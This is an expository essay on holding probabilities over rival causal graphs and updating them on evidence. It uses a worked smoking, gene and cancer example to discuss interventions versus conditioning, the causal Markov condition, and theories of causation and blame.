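# Uncertainty about causal structure: holding probabilities over rival causal graphs and updating them on evidence

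## What is an agent unsure of when it does not know what causes what?

Uncertainty about causal structure is uncertainty about what causes what. An agent can know exactly how often two things occur together and still not know why they do. The stock example in philosophy is smoking and lung cancer. Smokers get lung cancer more often than non-smokers. Smoking may cause the cancer, or a gene may both incline people to smoke and give them cancer, in which case smoking itself is harmless. The historical dispute ended long ago with the finding that smoking causes cancer, but an agent that knew only the correlation would have to take both explanations seriously. Epistemologists, statisticians, decision theorists and psychologists have all studied how such an agent should reason. A common approach is for it to assign a probability to each explanation and update those probabilities as evidence comes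 in.

### Graphs, mechanisms and worlds

A variable is a feature that can take different values. The smoking case needs three of them, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no: S (the person smokes), C (the person gets cancer) and G (the person carries the gene). A causal graph is a diagram of variables with arrows from direct causes to their effects and no cycles, so that no trail of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. The two explanations then look like this:

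- Direct hypothesis: S → C, with G connected to nothing.
- Gene hypothesis: S ← G → C, with no arrow between S and C.

On the gene hypothesis G is a common cause, a variable that causes two others and so makes them correlated.

The arrows a graph leaves out are as much a part of the hypothesis as the arrows it includes. Under the convention in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), graphs like these also rule out common causes that they don't show. Both hypotheses therefore exclude, say, poverty as a hidden common cause of smoking and cancer. Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If we add a variable T for tar in the lungs, the direct hypothesis might become S → T → C, where smoking is no longer a direct cause of cancer, even though the biology is the same.

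The graph shows which variables depend on which, but not how. Each variable also needs a mechanism, the rule by which its direct causes and chance determine its value. On the direct hypothesis, the mechanism for cancer has the form C = f(S, U), where U is a background variable that combines all other influences on cancer, including chance. A causal graph with a mechanism for every variable is a causal model. The model takes the values of the background variables as given, and these values make up the context. A causal model and a context form a setting, which determines a world, one complete assignment of values to the variables, such as "carries the gene, smokes, has no cancer".

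That world can come about under either hypothesis, so an agent could know the value of every variable for a given person and still not know which graph is right.

An agent's credence in a proposition is its degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. It might have credence 0.6 in the direct hypothesis and 0.4 in the gene hypothesis. Bayes' rule tells it how to revise a credence in a hypothesis H on learning evidence E:

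P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. The more probable the agent considered E given H, relative to E's overall probability, the more E raises its credence in H. If the agent accepts the gene hypothesis and learns that a stranger smokes, its credence that the stranger carries the gene rises, because carriers are more likely to smoke.

### Doubt about facts, strengths and arrows

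An agent is uncertain about causal structure when it does not know which arrows exist in the graph. It can be entirely sure of the graph and still not know whether the stranger carries the gene, a fact about one person that a genetic test would settle. It can also be sure that smoking causes cancer but unsure of the strength of the effect, such as whether smoking doubles the risk or multiplies it by ten.

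People run strength and structure together easily, and Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Structure and strength in causal induction*, argued that psychologists had done so too. The two leading models of human causal judgement both estimated strength, whereas a learner often wants to know whether there is any relationship to measure. Their paper opens with James Currie, an eighteenth-century ship's surgeon who doused fever patients with cold water. In one outbreak sixteen people fell ill and two died. Currie treated seven, all of whom recovered, which means that seven of the nine others recovered as well. One of the strength measures that Griffiths and Tenenbaum discuss is Cheng's causal power, the probability that the cause produces the effect when no other cause is at work:

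power = (P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause)) / (1 − P(effect | no cause))

For Currie's patients this comes to (1 − 7/9) / (1 − 7/9) = 1, the highest possible value. But if the water did nothing and the two deaths fell at random among the sixteen patients, both would be among the nine untreated patients in 36 of the 120 possible ways, or 30% of the time. So an agent can estimate the maximum strength for an arrow and still be very unsure whether the arrow exists. With a very large sample, an agent can instead become nearly certain that a weak effect exists.

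Doubt about whether a single arrow exists is nearly the same as doubt about its strength, with zero as one possible strength. But an agent that spreads its credence smoothly over a continuous range of strengths gives probability zero to every exact value, including zero, so it has ruled out that smoking is harmless before seeing any data. To avoid this, it must give "no arrow" a positive probability of its own, which amounts to credence in a graph. A strength of zero also doesn't help with the question of which way an arrow points.

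Bayesian statisticians keep two kinds of probability. In the notation of *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025), P(𝒢ᵢ | D) is the probability of graph i given the data D, and P(θᵢ | 𝒢ᵢ, D) is the distribution over the causal strengths θᵢ within that graph. The learner in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) also revises both from the same data. The strengths are conditional on the graph because some graphs lack the effect in question. For example, if a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking does not cause cancer, then there is no effect of smoking on cancer to measure.

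An agent that knows the causal graph and the probabilities exactly may still not fully know the mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal models gives the case of Ted, who was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. Suppose that asbestos causes lung cancer and that the risk is 0.11 with exposure and 0.06 without. If asbestos never protects anyone, then 6 of every 11 exposed people with cancer would have developed it anyway, so the probability that Ted would have stayed well without exposure is 5/11, or about 0.45. If asbestos protects some people while harming others, that probability can be as high as 1. The graph and the two risks are consistent with any value from 5/11 to 1.

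### Observing and intervening

Doubt about arrows matters because the same correlation supports different predictions, depending on the graph, about what would happen if someone changed a variable. Observing that a person does not smoke tells an agent something about the usual causes of smoking, because those causes fixed the value it observed. An intervention sets the variable from outside, so its usual causes no longer fix it. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of this framework, writes an intervention that sets S to 0 as do(S = 0). The intervention removes every arrow into S from the graph and leaves all other arrows and mechanisms unchanged.

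On the direct hypothesis no arrow points into S, so there is nothing to delete. Observing and intervening give the same answer:

P(C = 1 | do(S = 0)) = P(C = 1 | S = 0)

On the gene hypothesis the deletion removes the arrow from G to S. A person whom somebody has made to stop is as likely to carry the gene as anyone else, so the probability of cancer is an average over the whole population's genes:

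P(C = 1 | do(S = 0)) = P(C = 1 | G = 1) × P(G = 1) + P(C = 1 | G = 0) × P(G = 0) = P(C = 1)

If the agent only observes that a person doesn't smoke, the weights in that average would instead be P(G = 1 | S = 0) and P(G = 0 | S = 0). Non-smokers carry the gene less often, so the observed rate is lower. Suppose half of people smoke, and 20 in 100 smokers and 8 in 100 non-smokers get cancer. If everyone were made to stop smoking, the overall rate would drop from 14 in 100 to 8 in 100 under the direct hypothesis, but would stay at 14 in 100 under the gene hypothesis.

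The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry gives a starker example. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on one day in five. On those days, the deficiency gives her a 0.9 chance of eating a banana and a 0.9 chance of a migraine. On other days, each chance is 0.1. Eating bananas has no effect on her migraines, yet the probability of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats one and 0.12 on days when she does not. If someone else decides by coin toss whether she eats a banana, the probability of a migraine is 0.26 whether she eats one or not.

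Not every deliberate change counts as an intervention. Air pressure affects both barometer readings and storms, so an experimenter who moved the needle at random would find no correlation between its position and storms. But an experimenter who checked the pressure first, and freely chose to move the needle to match, would find the correlation intact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this case to show that acting freely is not enough, and sets out the conditions that the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock proposed. To test smoking's effect on cancer, the intervention alone must determine who smokes. It must not affect cancer by any route that bypasses smoking, as a campaign would if it also got people to eat better. Nothing that affects cancer by such a route may cause the intervention, so a doctor who persuades mainly non-carriers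 to stop has not intervened in the required sense. The intervention must also leave the other causes of cancer unchanged. A randomised trial aims to meet these conditions by assigning people to groups by chance.

The calculation for the gene hypothesis relied on an assumption: that once the agent knows whether someone carries the gene, learning whether they smoke tells it nothing more about their cancer. This is an instance of the causal Markov condition. In plain words, if an agent knows the values of a variable's direct causes, then no other variable in the graph gives it further information about that variable, except the variable's own effects. The condition lets the agent build the probability of a whole world by multiplying one factor per variable, each conditional only on that variable's direct causes:

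- Direct hypothesis: P(G, S, C) = P(G) × P(S) × P(C | S)
- Gene hypothesis: P(G, S, C) = P(G) × P(S | G) × P(C | G)

An intervention on S replaces the factor for S and keeps the rest.

Pearl and Thomas Verma proved that the condition holds if each variable depends on its direct causes plus a background term, and the background terms are independent of one another. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines treat it more as an empirical claim about well-chosen variables, and point out that the logic of randomised trials presupposes a special case of it. The condition can fail if the graph omits a common cause, because the background terms are then no longer independent. This is the main practical worry for smoking and cancer. It can also fail if a variable is too coarse. If the risk depends on how many copies of the gene a person has, and the variable G records only whether there are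 any, then knowing whether a carrier smokes still helps to predict cancer. Certain pairs of quantum particles violate the condition in a way that no choice of ordinary variables seems to repair, and Nancy Cartwright has argued that it need not hold wherever causes are genuinely chancy.

*The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation* (Weinberger, Williams and Woodward, 2023) pairs the condition with the principle of the common cause: if two variables are correlated, then one causes the other or they have a common cause. The principle narrows the structures that could explain a correlation to a short list, but it does not determine how to divide credence among them.

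### What a credence in a graph is about

Suppose the agent has credence 0.6 in the direct hypothesis. What would have to be so for that hypothesis to be true?

On the interventionist reading, the agent is unsure what would happen under interventions. An arrow from S to C means that intervening on S would change C if other interventions held all the remaining variables fixed at some set of values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulability describes two sets of equations that imply the same correlations among three measured variables but different results if someone changed one of them. The set that implies the correct results represents the causal facts. A credence of 0.6 in the direct hypothesis is then a credence of 0.6 in several conditional claims taken together, the main one being that cancer would become rarer if an intervention stopped people smoking. The graph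 is true or false regardless of what anyone believes or whether anyone ever carries out the experiment.

The reading does not reduce causation to something non-causal, since the conditions on an intervention are themselves causal. This circularity is not vicious, because an agent can recognise an intervention on smoking without knowing whether smoking causes cancer. It is enough to know, for instance, that the coin has no effect on cancer except through smoking. But the agent does need some causal knowledge, so it cannot test a causal hypothesis by experiment while in doubt about every causal question at once.

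A causal graph is true relative to a list of variables, as the tar example showed. McDonald, in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, adds that a model is accurate only relative to a space of possibilities. Gallow, in *A Theory of Structural Determination*, disputes the usual view that the truth of certain causal counterfactuals makes a model correct.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) raises a more troublesome point. Interventions are operations on a model, but people perform actions in the world, so someone has to decide which actions count as which interventions. Suppose cancer fell in a trial where people stopped smoking. A defender of the gene hypothesis could reply that the trial must have altered something else as well, so it was never a proper do(S = 0). Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if an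 action counts as an intervention only when the result matches the model's prediction, every model that fits the observed correlations passes every test. They also show that several attractive requirements on a rule for matching actions to interventions together force the rule to be circular. In practice, experimental protocols and background knowledge determine what counts, often tacitly. A credence in a graph is therefore testable only once the agent has settled, independently of the results, what would count as making people stop smoking.

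Jon Williamson's epistemic theory of causality starts with belief. *Epistemic Causality and Evidence-Based Medicine* (Russo and Williamson, 2010) holds that a causal claim indicates which inferences are appropriate, rather than reporting a physical relation like distance or gravitational attraction. *Calibration for Epistemic Causality* (Williamson, 2019) compares this with the Bayesian view of probability. For a Bayesian, to think rain 70% likely is to hold a belief of a certain strength about rain, and the belief need not be about some further thing called the probability. Similarly, to believe that smoking causes cancer is to hold a kind of belief that licenses certain predictions, explanations and attempts at control.

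The theory still allows for causal facts. According to Shan, Taylor and Williamson (2023), in *Epistemic causality and its application to the social and cognitive sciences*, A causes B if and only if every optimal method of forming causal beliefs would count the claim as established, given all particular matters of fact, past, present and future. If every such method would rule the claim out, A does not cause B. If the optimal methods disagree, it is indeterminate whether A causes B. Calling a graph true then means that ideal inquiry would compel belief in it. If the direct and gene hypotheses are the only candidates, the agent's credences in them must add up to 1 on the interventionist reading, but on the epistemic reading the agent may have to give some credence to there being no answer.

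It is also unclear whether the theory should use credences in graphs at all. Williamson represents an undecided agent by a set of graphs, arguing that a single graph cannot express a lack of commitment. The set must lie within what he calls the convex hull of the graphs that the evidence leaves open, which consists of every graph that contains all the arrows the open graphs share and no arrow that none of them has. The direct and gene graphs share no arrows and have three between them (S → C, G → S and G → C), so the hull contains all eight graphs that can be made from those three. One of the eight has no arrows, and by the Markov condition it would leave smoking and cancer uncorrelated, which the agent knows to be false. A further norm, on which Williamson takes no final position, would require the agent to keep the whole hull. A probability distribution over the two graphs avoids this.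 It records that the gene's two arrows are either both present or both absent and, unlike a bare set, it also records which hypothesis is likelier. Nothing in the theory seems to forbid such a distribution. Shan and colleagues themselves ask that a good method provide the degree of confidence an unsettled causal claim deserves, and one could take a credence of 0.6 in the direct hypothesis as a credence of 0.6 that ideal inquiry would establish it.

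The case for the epistemic theory rests largely on its rivals' difficulties. Some causes make no difference to whether their effect occurs, because something else would have brought it about anyway, and some causes are absences, which no physical process connects to anything. Shan and colleagues argue that no such counterexample could count against the epistemic theory, since any consideration strong enough to settle the case would also influence the result of every optimal method. I think the definition guarantees this immunity too neatly for it to count for much in the theory's favour.

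In practice the two readings differ less than one might expect. Shan and colleagues require an optimal method to yield causal claims that support successful prediction, explanation and control, and a method that endorsed the gene hypothesis would fail at control if cancer rates fell whenever an intervention stopped people smoking. Weinberger and colleagues suggest that the two readings should converge because interventions are often possible in our world and their results fit systematically with patterns of correlation, so methods that use both tend to succeed. The readings differ most where no intervention is possible even in principle, or where good methods would disagree forever. In those cases the interventionist needs an account of what makes the conditional claims true, while the epistemic theorist can say that there is nothing further to know.

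## How can rival graphs and known facts be put into one distribution?

An agent that is unsure about causes is usually also unsure about particular people, such as whether the next stranger smokes or carries the gene. These two kinds of uncertainty affect each other, and the agent can work out how only if a single probability distribution covers both.

It can build that distribution in three steps. It gives each candidate graph a probability. Within each graph, it spreads probability over the possible values of the parameters, the numbers that the arrows leave open, such as a smoker's risk of cancer. Then, for each graph with its parameters filled in, it calculates the probability of every world by multiplying one factor per variable, as the causal Markov condition allows. The result is a joint distribution:

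P(graph, parameters, world) = P(graph) × P(parameters | graph) × P(world | graph, parameters)

Any distribution over these three things can be factored this way, so using the formula requires no assumptions about causes. The graph determines which variables each part of the last factor is conditional on.

### The smoking example in numbers

Suppose the agent has credence 0.6 in the direct hypothesis and 0.4 in the gene hypothesis, and is sure of the (invented) numbers that go with each:

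- Direct hypothesis: half of people smoke and, independently, half carry the gene. Cancer has probability 0.20 in smokers and 0.08 in non-smokers, whether or not they carry the gene.
- Gene hypothesis: half of people carry the gene. Carriers smoke with probability 0.8 and others with probability 0.2. Cancer has probability 0.24 in carriers and 0.04 in others, whether or not they smoke.

Smokers have the same risk under both hypotheses. Under the gene hypothesis, 80% of smokers are carriers, so their risk is 0.8 × 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.20. Only 20% of non-smokers are carriers, so their risk is 0.08.

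Because the agent is sure of the parameters given the graph, the middle factor of the joint distribution is 1 and drops out. With two hypotheses and eight worlds, the distribution has sixteen probabilities. For example, the probability that the gene hypothesis is true and the person is a carrier who smokes and has cancer is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.0384.

| World | With direct hypothesis | With gene hypothesis | Total |
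|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier, smoker, cancer | 0.0300 | 0.0384 | 0.0684 |
| Carrier, smoker, no cancer | 0.1200 | 0.1216 | 0.2416 |
| Carrier, non-smoker, cancer | 0.0120 | 0.0096 | 0.0216 |
| Carrier, non-smoker, no cancer | 0.1380 | 0.0304 | 0.1684 |
| Non-carrier, smoker, cancer | 0.0300 | 0.0016 | 0.0316 |
| Non-carrier, smoker, no cancer | 0.1200 | 0.0384 | 0.1584 |
| Non-carrier, non-smoker, cancer | 0.0120 | 0.0064 | 0.0184 |
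| Non-carrier, non-smoker, no cancer | 0.1380 | 0.1536 | 0.2916 |
| Sum | 0.6000 | 0.4000 | 1.0000 |

Suppose the agent meets a smoker who carries the gene, but doesn't know whether this person has cancer. Only the top two rows fit, and they contain 0.15 for the direct hypothesis and 0.16 for the gene hypothesis. The agent's credence in the direct hypothesis therefore falls from 0.60 to 0.15 / 0.31, or about 0.48. Its view of what causes cancer shifts, even though it hasn't learned whether anyone has cancer, because smoking carriers make up 40% of the population on the gene hypothesis and only 25% on the direct hypothesis. (This assumes that the agent met the person by chance. A meeting at a clinic for carriers would call for a different calculation.) Meeting a carrier who doesn't smoke would have raised the credence to 0.79. Meeting a smoker with cancer whose gene status was unknown would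 have left it at 0.60, since such people are equally common on both hypotheses.

Learning about mechanisms can also change the agent's credence in particular facts. If the agent knows only that a stranger smokes, its credence that the stranger carries the gene is 0.31 / 0.50 = 0.62. If a geneticist then convinces it that the gene hypothesis is true, that credence rises to 0.80, even though the agent has learned nothing new about the stranger.

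Uncertainty about the parameters would not have changed the table. Suppose that, on the direct hypothesis, the agent thought smokers' risk equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.25. Its credence that a given smoker gets cancer would still be 0.20, because the prediction for one person depends only on the average risk. The uncertainty would start to matter with the second person, because on the direct hypothesis, observing one smoker with cancer would raise the probability of the higher risk from 0.5 to 0.625 and the predicted risk for the next smoker to about 0.21.

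### The same beliefs as a probability over settings

Chockler and Halpern point out in *Responsibility and Blame* that someone about to act may be unsure of both the facts (the context) and how the world works (the causal model). They represent the person's beliefs by one probability distribution over settings, each of which combines a causal model with a context.

A setting determines every outcome, so all the randomness has to go into the context. Under the direct hypothesis, if smoking never protects anyone from cancer, the context puts each person into one of three groups: 8% who would get cancer whether or not they smoked, 12% who would get it only if they smoked, and 80% who would not get it either way. The context also fixes whether the person carries the gene and whether they smoke. The setting "direct hypothesis, carrier, smoker, would get cancer only by smoking" has probability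 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.018. The matching setting for someone who would get cancer either way has probability 0.012. Both settings produce a smoking carrier with cancer, so their probabilities add up to the 0.030 at the top of the table.

For a single person, the probabilities of the contexts already account for the parameters. To learn a causal strength from many people, an agent must keep the parameters explicit or use contexts that cover the whole population, because the parameters connect one person's result to the next person's.

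Chockler and Halpern use settings to define blame. Their degree of responsibility is 1 if the outcome depended outright on the act, and 0 if the act was not a cause. Otherwise, it decreases with the number of other things that would have had to be different for the outcome to depend on the act. The degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility over the settings that the person considered possible before acting. For example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. That marksman has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10.

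The marksmen are unsure only of a fact, but someone can also be unsure of the causal model. In another of their examples, a doctor gives a patient a drug that turns out to be deadly to people with high blood pressure, and he dies. Chockler and Halpern give no figures, but suppose the doctor had credence 0.1 that the drug kills such people and, independently, credence 0.3 that this patient was one of them. Her degree of blame is the total probability of the settings in which the drug would kill him, which is 0.03. If she had given no credence to any model in which the drug kills, her blame would be 0. A lawyer might argue that she should have known about the side effect because it was in the medical literature, which would make her blame 0.3, and that she should therefore have measured his blood pressure, which would make it 1. Her degree of blame thus depends on which beliefs the court uses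 to judge her conduct.

His death is also evidence. If patients like him otherwise die 1% of the time, then after the death the doctor's credence in the side effect should rise from 0.10 to about 0.77, and her credence that he had high blood pressure from 0.30 to about 0.82. The death changes her beliefs about both the drug and the patient because the drug explains it only if the side effect is real and he had high blood pressure. Her degree of blame would be about 0.75 relative to these later beliefs. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have used the beliefs a person had, should have had, or came to have afterwards.

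*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the same distribution over settings. It defines the probability that an act leads to an outcome as the total probability of the settings in which performing the act would produce that outcome. This definition can be used to predict the results of interventions when the causal model is in doubt.

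### Predicting an intervention

In terms of graphs, the rule is to work out the prediction on each graph and average the predictions, weighting each by the graph's current probability:

P(y | do(x), data) = Σ P(graph | data) × P(y | do(x), graph, data)

The sum runs over the candidate graphs. Each term also averages over that graph's parameters if the agent is unsure of them.

Suppose someone forces a randomly chosen person to smoke. Under the direct hypothesis, the person's risk of cancer is 0.20. Under the gene hypothesis, it stays at 0.14, the rate in the whole population. The agent's prediction is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.14 = 0.176. If the person is forced to abstain instead, the prediction is 0.6 × 0.08 + 0.4 × 0.14 = 0.104.

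Adding the probabilities of the settings in which a person forced to smoke gets cancer gives the same answer. Under the direct hypothesis, these are the settings where the person would get cancer whether or not they smoke, or only if they smoke, and their probability is 0.6 × (0.08 + 0.12) = 0.12. Under the gene hypothesis, their probability is 0.4 × 0.14 = 0.056. The total is 0.176.

Observed smokers and non-smokers have risks of 0.20 and 0.08, a difference of 0.12. The agent expects forced smoking to make a difference of only 0.072, which is 60% of that. The difference is 0.12 under one hypothesis and zero under the other. The expected difference is the average of these two values, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis, so it need not equal either one, just as the expected roll of a die is 3.5.

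The weights change as the agent learns. After it has observed the smoker who carries the gene, its predictions move to about 0.169 for forced smoking and 0.111 for forced abstention. The weights are conditional on the data but not on do(x), because the fact that someone has intervened is not evidence about the graph, although the outcome of the intervention is.

### Why the average fits neither graph

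On the direct hypothesis, the gene is independent of smoking. On the gene hypothesis, smoking and cancer are independent both among carriers and among non-carriers. The averaged distribution, in the last column of the table, satisfies none of these conditions. The agent's credence that someone smokes is 0.62 if the person is a carrier and 0.38 if not. Among carriers, its credence in cancer is 0.22 for smokers and 0.11 for non-smokers. Every pair of variables is correlated, even when the agent knows the third. A causal graph over these three variables can represent these correlations only if it has an arrow between every pair, for example G → S, G → C and S → C.

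A single model of this third graph, on which the gene causes smoking and both cause cancer, can match only some of the unsure agent's predictions, so the agent's uncertainty is not equivalent to believing in that graph. Which predictions match depends on the numbers in the model. In one version, carriers smoke with probability 0.8 and non-carriers with probability 0.2, and the risk of cancer is 0.216 for smoking carriers, 0.144 for other carriers, 0.136 for smoking non-carriers and 0.064 for other non-carriers. Its predictions match the agent's about smoking and cancer, whether smoking is observed or forced, but not about how often carriers smoke. Another version reproduces the last column of the table exactly, but its predictions for interventions are wrong.

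| Probability for the next person | Unsure agent | All arrows, fitted to smoking and cancer | All arrows, fitted to the whole table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, observed smoker | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Cancer, observed non-smoker | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Cancer, forced to smoke | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.193 |
| Cancer, forced to abstain | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.087 |
| Smokes, given that the person is a carrier | 0.620 | 0.800 | 0.620 |

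If nobody can test for the gene, an agent that is certain of the model in the third column will make the same bets about the next person as the unsure agent. Their predictions can differ over a series of people. Suppose an experimenter forces one randomly chosen person after another to smoke, and the first develops cancer. The unsure agent's credence in the direct hypothesis rises to 0.68, and its predicted probability of cancer for the next person rises from 0.176 to 0.181. If 100 of the first 500 develop cancer, it becomes almost certain of the direct hypothesis and predicts 0.200. If only 70 do, it becomes almost certain of the gene hypothesis and predicts 0.140. The other agent predicts 0.176 throughout and attributes any other rate to chance, because it is certain of all three arrows and their strengths.

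That agent fails to learn because it is certain of the causal strengths as well as the graph. If it were unsure of the strengths, it would learn too. If it put credence 0.6 on strengths that make the gene irrelevant and 0.4 on strengths that make smoking harmless, it would be equivalent to the unsure agent, because an arrow with no effect is equivalent to no arrow. The unsure agent differs from one that believes in a mixed population, where smoking harms 60% of people and the gene governs the rest. The two make the same predictions for any one person, but the believer in a mixed population expects about 17.6% of a large group of people forced to smoke to get cancer, a rate that the unsure agent considers very unlikely.

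This makes it hard to read a standard causal model as a description of someone's beliefs. A causal Bayesian network combines a causal graph with a probability distribution for each possible intervention, including the case of no intervention. *Subjective causal networks and indeterminate suppositional credences*, by Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu, considers reading the graph as the structure an agent believes in, and the probabilities as the agent's credences on the supposition that someone intervenes. On that reading, the agent's credences must satisfy the Markov condition for the graph it believes in. The unsure agent's credences satisfy it only for a graph with all the arrows. The agent does not believe in that graph, and combining the graph with those credences gives predictions for interventions (0.193 and 0.087) that are not the agent's own.

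The difficulty remains even when an agent is certain of the graph. An agent might be sure that the gene and smoking are causally unconnected, but not know which of two towns it is in, and think the two equally likely. In one town 80% of people smoke and 80% carry the gene. In the other, both figures are 20%. Within each town, smoking and carrying the gene are independent. If the agent then meets a carrier, its credence that it is in the first town rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and its credence that the carrier smokes rises from 0.50 to 0.68. Its credences therefore correlate two variables that it believes are causally unconnected.

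Zhang and colleagues conclude that if we collapse a distribution over probability functions into a single function, and treat that function as everything the agent believes, we must give up the Markov condition for beliefs. They suggest that the proper representation is presumably the whole hierarchy, but leave the question open. The joint distribution is a hierarchy of this kind. Conditional on a graph and its parameters, the probabilities of worlds satisfy that graph's Markov condition, and only the average over graphs and parameters violates it. Zhang and colleagues' own remedy is to let credences be indeterminate, but *Imprecise Bayesian networks as causal models* argues that the Markov condition does not carry over easily to imprecise probabilities.

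### Is an intervention an event or an operation?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal models, Hitchcock calls the notation P(C = 1 | do(S = 1)) misleading because do(S = 1) "is not an event in the original probability space". The notation makes do(S = 1) look like just another piece of information, like S = 1. An event here is a set of worlds, and conditioning on it means discarding every other world and rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

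Under the gene hypothesis, the agent can't get the probability of cancer under forced smoking just by discarding worlds. The person smokes in four of the eight worlds. If the agent is certain of the gene hypothesis, those worlds have probabilities 0.096 (carrier, cancer), 0.304 (carrier, no cancer), 0.004 (non-carrier, cancer) and 0.096 (non-carrier, no cancer). The agent could condition on any of the fifteen non-empty sets of these worlds, and none would give cancer the probability of 0.14 that it has under forced smoking. To reach 0.14, the agent has to change the ratio of carriers to non-carriers from 4:1 to 1:1 while keeping the risk within each group the same. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) includes a machine-checked proof that intervening and conditioning differ when two variables are connected only by a common cause, as they are in the gene hypothesis.

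On Hitchcock's account, an intervention therefore turns one distribution into another by replacing the factor for smoking and keeping the rest. *Interventions and Conditional Probabilities* (Hausman 2010) likewise distinguishes intervening, which changes the distribution, from conditioning, which takes it as given.

The case for the opposite view starts from the words "original probability space". Nothing stops an agent from using a larger one. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, contrast conditioning on an event with conditioning on an action that brings the event about, and the action can be an event too. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, builds an argument on the principle that an agent should condition on its total evidence. Someone who intervenes learns more than that S = 1 is true. They learn that S = 1 has been made true, with the context still whatever it was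 before. Huber's recipe is to condition on S = 1 together with each possible context, and then to average the results using the contexts' old probabilities:

Pₓ(y) = Σ P(y | x, context) × P(context)

Under the gene hypothesis, holding the gene fixed is enough. The formula gives 0.24 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.14, the right answer for forced smoking. Conditioning on S = 1 alone would replace the two weights of 0.5 with 0.8 and 0.2.

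The recipe runs into a problem when the context is complete, because a complete context determines whether the person would smoke if left alone. For anyone who would not, that context and S = 1 have joint probability zero, so the ordinary definition of conditional probability requires dividing zero by zero. Huber recognises that some of the conditional probabilities may be undefined and observes that one can always consult the causal model instead. But the answer then comes from the model and not from the distribution, so Huber concedes a good deal to Hitchcock.

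Holding the gene fixed gives the right prediction for forced smoking under either hypothesis, 0.20 under the direct hypothesis and 0.14 under the gene hypothesis. But if the unsure agent applies the same formula to its averaged distribution, it gets 0.193 instead of 0.176. The formula conditions on S = 1 and G = 1, and finding that someone smokes and carries the gene is evidence for the gene hypothesis if they chose to smoke, but not if they were forced to. To get 0.176, the agent must hold both the graph and the gene fixed, then average over both at the end. Huber presents it as an advantage that the recipe requires no particular causal model, only a division of the variables into background variables and the rest. An agent whose distribution is an average over several models cannot claim that advantage.

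Huber also links interventions to what the philosopher David Lewis called imaging. An intervention moves each context's probability from the world the context produces to the world it would produce under the intervention, so probability is transferred between worlds instead of being eliminated from some of them. Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026), in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, illustrate the contrast with a fire alarm that sounds in 98% of fires and 15% of the time when there is no fire. Alice starts with credence 0.005 in a fire in her office building. If she learns that the alarm has gone off, her credence in a fire rises to 0.032. If a friend she trusts tells her that a malfunction set it off, her credence in a fire stays at 0.005. In both cases she gives the building's evacuation a probability of 0.98. Gebharter and colleagues derive both responses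 from one causal model, and they warn that imaging by itself permits almost any transfer of probability between worlds. Transfers that would change the alarm's causes have to be ruled out, and they think only an account of causal structure can do this.

In *Position: Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) make the most thorough attempt to keep everything inside one distribution. Their example is aspirin. People with worse headaches take more of it, so in a survey larger doses can go with longer headaches even if aspirin works. To predict what an assigned dose would do, Mlodozeniec et al. add a second copy of the variables, for hypothetical people whose doses someone else chooses. They assume that headaches are as severe in this group as in the survey, that headache length depends on dose and severity as before, and that dose no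 longer depends on severity. The two copies share their parameters, so the survey informs the prediction through ordinary conditioning, and the prediction averages over the remaining uncertainty about the parameters.

The unsure agent can do the same for smoking if the two copies share the graph as well. It adds variables G*, S* and C* for a person forced to smoke, then computes the probability that C* = 1, which is 0.176, or 0.169 once the data include the smoker who carries the gene. The calculation uses only conditioning. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat the do-notation as a convenient shorthand for this larger distribution. Rohde (2022), in *Causal Inference, is just Inference*, had already argued that causal inference needs only Bayesian conditioning.

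The shorthand makes the choice of graph matter more. In an ordinary Bayesian network, the graph represents only independences, so a modeller can replace it with any Markov equivalent graph, meaning one that implies the same independences among the observed variables. S → C and C → S are equivalent because neither implies any independence. They are no longer interchangeable when the modeller uses the graph to predict the effects of interventions, because forcing people to smoke can change the cancer rate under S → C but not under C → S.

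Mlodozeniec and colleagues regard the dispute as mainly a matter of words. They take Pearl's claim that statistics cannot answer causal questions to be about the study of associations among observed variables, and they don't dispute that claim. This seems right mathematically, but their larger distribution depends on the assumption that headaches would respond to an assigned dose as they respond to a chosen one, which no amount of survey data could supply. Hitchcock's rule for replacing one factor and keeping the others depends on it too. Hitchcock grants that an agent who knows she is intervening will believe in a structure with no arrow into her own action, and in that structure conditioning and intervening give the same result.

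*Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) makes such assumptions explicit. It adds a variable, called a regime indicator, that shows whether people choose for themselves, are assigned the treatment, or are assigned to go without it. The simplest way to connect the regimes is to assume that the response to the treatment has the same distribution whether people chose it or were assigned it, but the paper warns that this is often hard to justify. In the smoking example, the direct hypothesis includes this assumption for cancer given smoking. Under the gene hypothesis, that assumption is false, and the distribution of cancer given the gene stays the same instead. People who disagree about the arrows therefore disagree about which probabilities would stay the same under an intervention.

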